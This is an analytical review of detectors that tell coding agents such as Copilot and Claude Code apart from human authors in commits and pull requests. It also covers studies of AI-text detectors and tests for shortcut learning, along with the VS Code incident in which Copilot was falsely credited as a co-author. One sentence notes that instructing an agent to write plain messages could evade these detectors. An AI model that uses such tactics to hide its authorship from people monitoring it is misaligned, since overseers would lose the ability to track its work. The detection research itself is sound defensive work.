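|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 0.945 | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 0.717 | 0.503 | 0.446 |
| Weighted average | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.947 |
| Macro average | 0.894 | 0.837 | 0.803 |

Removing every marker lowered weighted F1 by 0.026 and Claude Code's F1 by 0.271. Claude Code is so rare in the data that its drop accounts for only about 0.004 of the 0.026. Devin accounts for more than twice as much, although its F1 fell by only 0.067.

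Ghaleb argues that most of the signal survives, and the argument is good for the common agents. Always answering "Codex" would give a weighted F1 of 0.51 on these data, whereas the detector without any markers scores 0.947. The experiment with names is the most persuasive evidence. After the first two stages, an agent's name still appeared in the prose of about a fifth of Copilot's and Devin's pull requests. A simple rule that looked for names in this text scored 0.652, so the names carry information. But restoring them raised the detector's weighted F1 by only 0.004, because it could already tell the agents apart by how they write.

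A second test used the numerical features in place of the text. Dropping eight features that reflect templates and formatting, such as checklists, links and multi-line messages, lowered weighted F1 from 0.883 to 0.843. With text length dropped as well, weighted F1 was still 0.762.

The argument is much weaker for Claude Code. Ghaleb calls 0.446 the only non-circular estimate of how recognisable the agent is, and warns that the 0.717 describes how well a detector can identify it "while it cooperates".

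Judging from the method, these losses appear to come from retraining the detector on text altered in the same way as the test text. A detector already in use, trained on messages with signatures, could do worse when the signatures disappear. Ghaleb treats the 0.446 as the result of a user deleting the markers, but that would hold only for a detector trained on text without them.

XGBoost with 41 features computed from the cleaned text had a weighted F1 of 0.954 and a macro F1 of 0.854, compared with 0.972 and 0.89 in January. This comparison is rough because the feature definitions and model settings may not match exactly, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the signatures.

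The remaining signal is mostly in how agents describe their changes. On a balanced sample, the text of descriptions and commit messages alone gave an F1 of 0.890, and the code alone gave 0.589. Adding the code to all the other features changed the score from 0.909 to 0.907. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing code, and none helped much. A user is less likely to remove this writing style by accident than to remove signature lines, but could use a project's instruction file to tell an agent to write short, plain messages. Ghaleb identifies this as an easy way to evade detection but did not test it.

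The August study also included the time-split test recommended in the January study. After training on the earliest 70% of pull requests, the text detector had a weighted F1 of 0.933 on the latest 30%, down from 0.947. F1 was 0.71 for Devin, 0.65 for Cursor and 0.43 for Claude Code. Macro F1 was 0.749, so Codex and Copilot must still have averaged about 0.98. With the original mix of agents, the five scores would give a weighted F1 of about 0.92. The later pull requests must therefore have included a larger share from the agents that are easy to recognise, which hid part of the decline.

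### From pull requests to commits

Neither score applies when a maintainer doesn't know whether an agent was involved. Ghaleb tested that case separately, using 6,618 pull requests that AIDev lists as human. *AgenTag* distinguished agents from humans with an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample. Its F1 was still 0.86 when the agents' pull requests came from projects as popular as the humans', which makes it less likely that the detector was relying on the kind of project. However, Ghaleb found explicit evidence of AI help, such as a signature line, in 334 (5.0%) of the pull requests listed as human.

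In October, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested detectors on single commits and kept the natural mix of agents and humans. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects. About 5 million of these predate the wide use of coding agents and served for comparison. They tested the detectors on 2.7 million recent commits, 5.9% of them by agents, and only on projects the detectors had not been trained on.

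| | Ghaleb, January | Ghaleb, August | Horikawa and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of five agents? | Which of five agents? Agent or human? | Agent or human? |
| Unit | Pull request | Pull request | Commit |
| Codex included | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signature lines | No removal described | Removed | Removed |
| Weighted F1 | 0.972 | 0.957 for naming the agent | 0.919 |

The bottom row looks like a gentle decline, but the three scores answer different questions about different things and don't form a series.

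The detector that scored 0.919 used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to the rarer ones. For agent commits alone, its precision was 0.332 and its recall 0.497, which gives an F1 of 0.40. Of the roughly 240,000 commits it flagged, about 160,000 were labeled human. Some of those may be unsigned work by agents, which would make the true precision higher. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know which way the imperfect labels bias the results.

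Weighted F1 is high here because 94% of the commits are human. Labelling every commit as human would find no agents and still score 0.912. The team's XGBoost detector found 47% of the agent commits but scored lower, at 0.875.

The low precision was predictable from the August results and an estimate of the agent share. *AgenTag*'s balanced F1 of 0.89 is what a detector would score if it caught 89% of agent pull requests and wrongly flagged 11% of human ones. With those rates and an agent share of 5.9%, precision would be 0.34. The close match with 0.332 is partly luck, because pull requests and commits are different units.

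A more capable model did not solve the problem. Horikawa and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 16 examples and asked it to score each commit in a sample of 4,000. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.802, compared with 0.783 for XGBoost on the same commits, a difference within the margin of error. If agents made up their real share of the commits, GPT-6 Sol's precision would be 0.143.

### How much of it is message length

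Agents write longer commit messages than people do. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. Horikawa and colleagues ran several tests of how much their XGBoost detector depended on message length.

Retraining the detector without the commit-message features lowered its AUC from 0.792 to 0.645. Leaving out any other single family of features barely changed the AUC.

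They also built a baseline from just three numbers: the words in the message, the lines changed and the files changed. Its AUC was 0.789, compared with 0.792 for the full set of 32 features. The three numbers therefore achieve 99% of the full detector's improvement over random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. The other features may well carry information of their own, but they added almost nothing to this detector's AUC.

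In a third test they kept the detector as it was and changed the comparison. They paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same project, month and programming language, with a message and a change in the same size range:

| Agent | AUC, all test commits | AUC, size-matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.786 | 0.543 |
| Copilot | 0.824 | 0.692 |

For Claude Code, the detector then scored 0.543, close to guessing, and TF-IDF did a little better at 0.600. Matching removes real evidence along with the dependence on length, since Claude Code does write long messages. It also limits the test to commits that have a human counterpart of similar size. The 0.543 is therefore closer to what would remain if agents and people wrote messages of the same length than to a forecast of performance in the field. The difference in length could shrink if agents wrote shorter messages or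 people wrote longer ones, and human messages had already become longer since the period before AI assistants.

The matched pairs also showed that removing the lines that name a tool had left other traces of Copilot's workflow, including co-author lines that credit a person and an "Initial plan" line that Copilot puts in its first commit. Removing those lines too lowered TF-IDF's AUC for Copilot on the matched pairs from 0.907 to 0.737. In the sample the team checked, 85% of Copilot's messages had a co-author line of some kind, compared with 6% of human messages.

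### Unfamiliar agents and later months

New coding agents appear often, so Horikawa and colleagues trained detectors on four agents and tested them on the fifth. When Claude Code was the fifth, XGBoost's AUC was 0.702, which is mediocre but well above chance. Yet it found only roughly 700 of Claude Code's 141,034 commits, a recall of 0.005, because the team had set the threshold for flagging a commit on the other four agents and almost nothing from Claude Code scored that high. Of the commits it flagged, 6.9% were Claude Code's, barely better than flagging commits at random, since Claude Code wrote 6.0% of the commits in that test. With the threshold at 0.5, recall would have been 0.123.

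Some newcomers were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.9 for Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules, though Devin had only 75 commits in the data. Training on Claude Code taught the detector to look for long messages, which may have helped it find these agents.

To measure the effect of time, the team trained a detector on data from June 2025 and left it unchanged for the next 14 months. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. Since the detector was fixed, the commits must have changed. In February 2026, 26.3% of Copilot's messages contained the "Initial plan" line. By April only 8.8% did, though the line later became more common again. The bulleted list that GitHub creates when it merges several commits into one also became rarer and then more common over the same months. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that the changing template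 may explain the fall and recovery in AUC, but they haven't shown that it was the cause.

In August, Ghaleb had classed the "Initial plan" commit as a habit, a trait that identifies Copilot unintentionally and remains when signatures are removed. That commit came first in 97% of Copilot's pull requests. The October study examined commits that reached a project's main branch, where merging can rewrite messages, so the two percentages are not comparable. Still, a habit that a vendor or a merge setting can alter within two months is not much safer to depend on than a signature. Ghaleb concedes that such traits are probably specific to a version of the tool.

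The same frozen detector's precision for Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320 over the period. But Claude Code's share of the test commits also grew, from 0.3% to 10.8%, which raises precision even if detection doesn't improve. Monthly recall never exceeded 0.091. Retraining on newer commits helped for Claude Code but brought no clear gain for Copilot. By August 2026, a TF-IDF detector trained on all the earlier months had an AUC of 0.801 for Claude Code, compared with 0.631 for one trained on June 2025 alone.

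### A co-author line on human work

All of these tests take markers away. In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, added one where it didn't belong.

In March, VS Code gained a setting, off by default, that adds Copilot's signature line to commits containing AI-generated code. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git* recounts that on 16 April a Microsoft employee approved a change that turned it on for everyone who had not chosen otherwise. The new default was the broadest option, which counts even automatic completions as AI involvement. Developers then found Copilot credited on commits they had written entirely themselves, in some cases after they had disabled the editor's AI features. The editor added the line after the developer had finished the commit message, so nobody could see it in time to delete it. heise online's *WTF* also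 reports complaints from several users who had not used Copilot at all.

Microsoft announced in its release notes of 29 April, *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026), that Copilot would become a co-author by default, but only for changes it had made in "chat and agent workflows". When heise online checked its copy of that version, it found this narrower option selected. Horikawa and colleagues, citing an update from Microsoft, report that the default changed in three consecutive releases, which may explain why the accounts differ.

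The employee apologised for turning the feature on without enough scrutiny. Microsoft switched the default back to off and, as It's FOSS reports, fixed the fault that had credited Copilot when it was not in use. TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow* dates the reversal to version 1.119, released on 6 May according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026). Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer who worried that false credit could make them seem to use an AI tool that an employer had not approved.

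None of these accounts gives the number of affected commits, so the damage to a detector can only be illustrated with hypothetical figures. Suppose a detector flags every commit with an AI signature, which appears in 90% of agent commits and 0.1% of human ones. If agents write 5.9% of commits, precision is 98%. If the editor adds the signature to 5% of human commits, precision falls to 53%, while recall stays at 90%.

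A detector that ignores signature lines, as *AgenTag* does, would not be affected by false ones when it judges a commit, but they could still affect its training labels. Horikawa and colleagues identified Copilot by its account, so the false lines could not cause human commits to be labeled as Copilot's in their data, though their rule that a human commit has no AI signature probably excluded some human work. They identified Claude Code by its signature, as AIDev's compilers had. If a tool wrongly added Claude Code's line to human commits, those commits would be labeled as the agent's, and a detector trained on them would learn to treat those people's writing as the agent's.

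No check on the January data could have revealed the false Copilot lines, because its pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and the setting that added those lines didn't exist until March 2026. The risk of missing signatures was easier to foresee, because users could switch signatures off. Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets users or their administrators remove its signature. But to see that this could affect the January detector, a developer would first have had to know that the multi-line share was counting signatures.

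## Whether these checks find the weakness before deployment

A check is worth running before release only if its result differs between detectors that will fail in the field and detectors that won't. To find out whether it does, researchers need cases where the answer is already known. They can plant a shortcut, or test finished detectors on new data to see which lose accuracy.

### Planted shortcuts

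In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the same feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had the feature in training. Networks that switched on more than 85% of these images counted as shortcut models, and those that switched on fewer than 10% counted as normal.

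The researchers then compared attribution maps, which shade each part of an image by its share of the credit. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and 0.2 to 0.4 is weak. Four attribution methods gave these results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and a map with all the credit on the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
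| Normal model on tagged images, and a map with all the credit on the tag | 0.46–0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network used it. But they also assigned the tag considerable importance when the network ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to a tester who knew about it.

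The last row of the table represents a tester who doesn't suspect the tag and has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this tester. Their figures are less clear, because three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so the two models' maps did look different. But a tester rarely has a normal copy of the detector to compare against, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

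*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for classifiers that take an image and a text together. The method edits both until the prediction changes, then restores the original image and the original text separately to see how much each contributes. It flags a prediction if the balance between image and text is unusual compared with a reference set of other predictions. The researchers tested it on shortcuts they had planted: a small mark in the corner of digit images, a line in the text naming a site, and a hospital code on X-rays. At the main threshold, the method flagged every prediction that followed an image shortcut and 73.8% of those that followed the text shortcut, with no false alarms.

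The two designs differ in ways that favour the newer method. Hasić and colleagues tested only inputs that contained the shortcut and on which the classifier had demonstrably followed it. Their shortcuts were also rare, appearing in 2% of the digit inputs and 6% of the X-ray studies, so a prediction based on one stood out. The marker detector from the running example uses the marker on every item, and 46% of its test items carry it, so its predictions would probably all look normal. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may escape detection.

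The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. The tests included only 15 digit inputs and 10 X-ray studies without the shortcut, so the Wilson intervals for the false-alarm rate reach 20% and 28%. The method flags any input that ranks among the least typical tenth of the reference set, so it would eventually flag some harmless ones.

Even a rare shortcut can greatly reduce accuracy on the inputs that contain it. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained the language model GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative reviews, using 72 reviews, about 0.3% of the training set. Putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews then lowered accuracy on those reviews from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. A random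 test split would contain the names in about 0.3% of its reviews, so they could change the accuracy measured on it by no more than about 0.3 percentage points.

In this study, LIME and a new attribution method both separated the planted names from random names well. The new method, which takes its scores from the parts of the network that decide the label, left a wider gap between the two groups and ran the model once per review, compared with 3,000 times for LIME. But Eshuijs and colleagues scored only the position where they had put a name. Their experiment shows that attribution can confirm a suspicion about a name, but not whether an analyst reading whole reviews would have suspected the actors' names.

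Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, came closer to a blind search, with a method that isn't given a sound to look for. They trained classifiers to recognise a sound from recordings in which another sound was always present, such as applause with laughter. The method silences short stretches of a recording to find the ones that affect the prediction, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio models then describe what remains, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of the same class.

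| Sound to recognise | Companion in training | Change in recall on recordings without the companion | Concepts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | −0.08 | Laughter, applause |
| Car | Male speech | −0.13 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | −0.27 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird | Wind | −0.18 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | +0.01 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

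The recall figures average the target sound with all the other sounds. The method identified three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned and described the fourth, wind, only vaguely. It didn't report a clock for the dog classifier, which had apparently not learned that shortcut.

The scoring was generous because a list passed if it contained the expected concept, whatever else was on it. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the list was beep, applause, crowd noise and explosion. A developer who didn't know the answer would have had three possible shortcuts to investigate. One of them, crowd noise, might be a real shortcut, since 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd-related labels. Differences in difficulty also partly explain the drop for birds. A classifier trained without wind scored 0.76 on recordings without wind and 0.85 on windy ones, so the windy recordings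 were easier anyway.

All of these successes required inputs that contained the shortcut. A developer usually has plenty of such inputs, because a test set from the same collection contains the same shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues' hardest condition is therefore less typical than it sounds, at least for a marker on 90% of the positives. The harder step is to recognise which of the influential features people will misuse.

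### Detectors that lost accuracy on new data

Planted shortcuts are simpler than those in real collections, so the checks should also be judged on how well they explain failures that nobody arranged. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues trained detectors of AI-written text on 30 features such as word variety, punctuation and paragraph count. They used two public collections, PAN CLEF (essays, news and fiction) and the more varied COLING. The best detector trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 of 0.9734 on that collection, second on the benchmark's leaderboard.

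| Detector | F1 on PAN CLEF | F1 on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine trained on PAN CLEF | 0.973 | 0.766 |
| XGBoost trained on PAN CLEF | 0.969 | 0.672 |
| XGBoost trained on COLING | 0.786 | 0.785 |
| Random forest trained on COLING | 0.800 | 0.803 |

The detectors trained on PAN CLEF performed much worse on COLING, while those trained on COLING performed almost as well on PAN CLEF as on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may have produced more robust detectors, or that COLING is harder.

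They also tested the best detector from each collection on texts by three language models that neither collection included:

| Detector trained on | Gemini 3 Pro texts missed | DeepSeek V3.2 texts missed | GPT-5.2 texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | 0.4% | 0.8% | 23.3% |
| COLING | 18.4% | 3.5% | 3.4% |

The low miss rates of the detector trained on COLING are less impressive given how many human texts it also flags. In an analysis of 10,000 COLING test texts, the random forest caught 6,141 of 6,280 AI texts but also flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human ones, or 74%. Its F1 on those texts works out to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for flagging every text. If the mix of classes was the same, the XGBoost detector whose F1 fell to 0.672 did worse on COLING than flagging every text would have.

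SHAP then ranked the variety of word classes, such as nouns and verbs, highest on PAN CLEF, and the number of paragraphs and the compressibility of the text highest on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned patterns specific to each collection instead of general signs of machine writing. That is plausible for paragraph count, which is largely a matter of formatting. Among the texts that the random forest classified correctly, the typical AI text had one paragraph and the typical human text had 17.

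However, they ran SHAP after they knew about the losses, so it explained the failure rather than predicting it. Different rankings also don't prove a fault, because two collections can favour different legitimate features. The comparison relies on one attribution method, and *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that results from a single method can't support general claims about how stable a model's explanations are. Mohseni and colleagues likewise advise against relying on SHAP alone for malware detectors.

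Part of the loss may come from an inconsistency in how the leading PAN CLEF feature was calculated. Pudasaini and colleagues define this feature as an entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses the different word classes. Its average for human texts is 2.3 on PAN CLEF and 12.0 on COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 word classes, and English has a few dozen at most. The COLING values look more like a count of the word classes in each text. If the team calculated the feature differently for the two collections, any detector that relied heavily on it could fail on COLING. With an attribution ranking, the developers would at least have known which feature to inspect first.

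In *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems*, Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues (2026) tested detectors in the field without labelling anything by hand. They collected Reddit posts and YouTube comments from 2019, when hardly anyone could have been posting AI-written text, so almost every flag on them must be a false alarm.

Before the audit, the researchers tuned the trainable detectors to wrongly flag 1% of human texts in their original test data. One of these detectors was Ghostbuster, whose developers had published an F1 of 99.0%. On the 2019 posts, Ghostbuster flagged 12.5% to 21.4%, depending on the forum or channel. RAIDAR, also trainable, flagged 8.7% to 17.9%, and RADAR, which users can't retrain, flagged 40% to 73%. On comments about LGBTQ+ topics, Ghostbuster's rate rose to between 27% and 30%.

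An increase of this size would make most detectors unusable for moderation. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the posts and a detector caught 95% of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, 91% of its flags would be correct. With the 17.3% rate that Ghostbuster reached on comments about CNN videos, only 38% would be correct. Ghostbuster also flagged 17.6% of CNN comments from 2024, almost the same share as in 2019, so the share it flags is a poor measure of how much AI text appeared between those years.

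On real posts, the audit could measure only false alarms, because nobody knew which of the recent posts AI had written. In a separate test, Dutta and colleagues ran comments through paraphrasing models twice, and they report that the detectors identified the paraphrased comments as AI-generated with 99% confidence. The researchers did not identify the features behind the false alarms. The audit shows that a high F1 did not carry over to ordinary social media, but a detector with many well-balanced features could fail the same way if its training texts were unlike Reddit posts.

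Few studies have tested whether the result of a check correlates with the size of a later loss. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* found a strong link for gradient boosting but much weaker ones for other kinds of model. In *UNMASK* by Ravuru and Srivastava, BERT used more of the surface patterns in the editing test than RoBERTa did. It also had lower accuracy (52% compared with 74%) on HANS, a test set designed to expose this kind of dependence. This is consistent with a link, but two models can't establish a trend, and RoBERTa is the stronger model in general.

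### Release decisions

A prospective study would provide much stronger evidence. Developers would run the checks on a set of detectors before release, record which ones they expected to fail, and compare those predictions with what happened in use. None of the studies above did this. Recent preprints on shortcut detection do not appear to include such a study either, though medical journals or companies' own records may. In the GitHub case, the January feature ranking preceded the August and October tests, but nobody had used it to predict how much accuracy the detector would lose.

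Even an accurate check helps only if the people who approve a release act on it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants looked at the output of a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had heard that the classifier might rely on a shortcut, and others had not. The median ratings were:

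| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants who saw any kind of explanation rated the shortcut model 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions. The explanations seem to have made people more hesitant, but a 3 is the middle of the scale and hardly a rejection. Seeing influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so it did not help participants tell the two models apart. Only participants who were warned and shown the importance of named concepts clearly rejected the shortcut model.

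That last method, TCAV, requires the tester to name the suspicious concept in advance. Its scores may also be unreliable. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the change in a classifier's output when the concept was hidden in the image. The rank correlation was 0.19 to 0.32 for photographs of faces and at most 0.12 for those of objects and scenes.

It is unclear how far the deployment ratings apply to security teams. The participants had nothing at stake, and a blurred background is easier to overlook than a table line that reads "share of multi-line messages: 44.7%". But Ghaleb had that line in January and took the feature for a writing habit.

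Trials of explanations for single decisions also give mixed results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments in which people judged texts with a model's help, including one on spotting deceptive writing. How much explanations could improve people's judgments differed substantially between the two tasks. The paper recommends first running a pilot without explanations to see what people miss. A trial of release decisions would also need to compare reviewers with and without attributions, since those who know a detector's field well may suspect the right feature anyway.

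Some researchers ask for more than an aggregate score before anyone relies on a detector. For high-stakes uses such as accusing students of cheating, Pudasaini and colleagues want institutions to require test results from other domains that resemble the intended use. They also want an explanation of each decision and a ban on automatic punishment based only on a detector's score. The first requirement has the most evidence behind it, because testing on other domains exposed the losses in their own study. For attribution, Adebayo and colleagues advise testing a suspected shortcut on inputs that contain it and explaining the class it points to.

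### What checking costs

A statistical check can flag features that the classifier doesn't use. Ravuru and Srivastava searched two sentiment datasets for surface patterns that predicted the label, and their statistical screen picked out ten in each. They ran an editing test on the 13 patterns that occurred often enough and found that the classifier used none of them. A developer who relied on the statistics alone would have had 13 false leads. The patterns were mostly words that express sentiment, so their link with the label was to be expected.

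Acting on these false leads would have had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers corrected one of the classifiers for the harmless patterns anyway, its accuracy fell from 92.07% to 91.85%.

A method that reviews individual predictions produces false alarms in proportion to the number of inputs. At a looser threshold, Hasić and colleagues' method caught 81.0% of the predictions that followed the text shortcut and wrongly flagged 4.4% of harmless digit inputs. Suppose a developer ran it on 10,000 inputs, of which 200 followed the shortcut. It would flag 162 of those and about 431 harmless ones, so nearly three quarters of the inputs an analyst had to review would be false alarms. The method takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so the whole set would take 125 to 197 hours. Checking a sample of a few hundred inputs is more realistic, but the sample would contain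 only a few that followed a rare shortcut.

Removing a real dependence can also lower a detector's aggregate score, which makes the correction look like a loss. Ravuru and Srivastava corrected a BERT classifier of toxic comments that had partly learned to associate mentions of certain identities, such as religious groups, with toxicity. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, while accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

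Other corrections were less successful. One that erased the unwanted patterns from BERT's internal representation lowered accuracy on sentence comparison by about 15 points. Another, applied to toxic-comment detection, wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned an identity group than the same correction based on simple word statistics, but it missed more toxic comments aimed at those groups. A developer therefore has to recheck recall for each class after the correction.

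Eshuijs and colleagues made a less demanding repair by switching off the few components of GPT-2 that responded to the planted names. The average loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews changed by less than one point. But they knew which names they had planted, which made the right components much easier to find.

Whether to drop a useful feature depends on how likely people are to misuse it. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.96 with the feature and 0.94 without it, and misuse would reduce the 0.96 to 0.50. Keeping the feature gains 0.02 if nobody misuses it and loses 0.44 if somebody does. On average, dropping it is better if the chance of misuse exceeds 0.02/0.46, or about 4%. The developer can measure the F1 with and without the feature before release, but has to estimate the chance of misuse from knowledge of the field.

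### Testing on another source or a later period

A simpler alternative is to test the finished detector on data from another source. The tester doesn't need to suspect a particular feature, understand the model or interpret a ranking. Such tests revealed the losses in AI-text detection. In intrusion detection, testing on a second network revealed a near-total failure that didn't show up on the original test set. Dutta and colleagues' audit was also possible before release, because the 2019 posts already existed.

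Most of the work is finding suitable data with reliable labels. Dates provided such labels for human writing, but they can't show that a recent text is AI-written or that an old program is harmless.

Testing on a second source can also be misleading. If Pudasaini and colleagues had trained only on COLING and used PAN CLEF as the outside test, they would have seen almost no loss in F1. They might have concluded that the random forest was robust, although it flagged 74% of human texts and missed 18% of texts by Gemini 3 Pro. An outside test should include separate results for each class and preferably use more than one outside source.

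The choice of detector can also change. The support vector machine with the best F1 on PAN CLEF averaged only 0.64 on a third collection of news, essays and other texts. Combining it with three models that had scored slightly lower on PAN CLEF raised the average to 0.95, so at least one of the three probably transferred much better than the support vector machine.

Testing on new data can reveal that a detector fails but not why, and the right repair depends on the cause. Dutta and colleagues retrained RAIDAR on human posts that it had wrongly flagged, repeating the process until it met the 1% target on their validation data. On YouTube comments from 2019, its false-positive rate fell from 13.9% to 11.0% for CNN, from 16.9% to 15.3% for MSNBC and from 14.8% to 9.3% for Fox News. The improvement was modest, perhaps because the added posts did not isolate the features responsible. Attribution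 and removal tests are more useful once a developer has failing inputs to examine.

Data from another source or a later period also can't show how a detector will perform when attackers start forging a field they have so far left alone. A removal test can show this if the developer thinks to remove that field.
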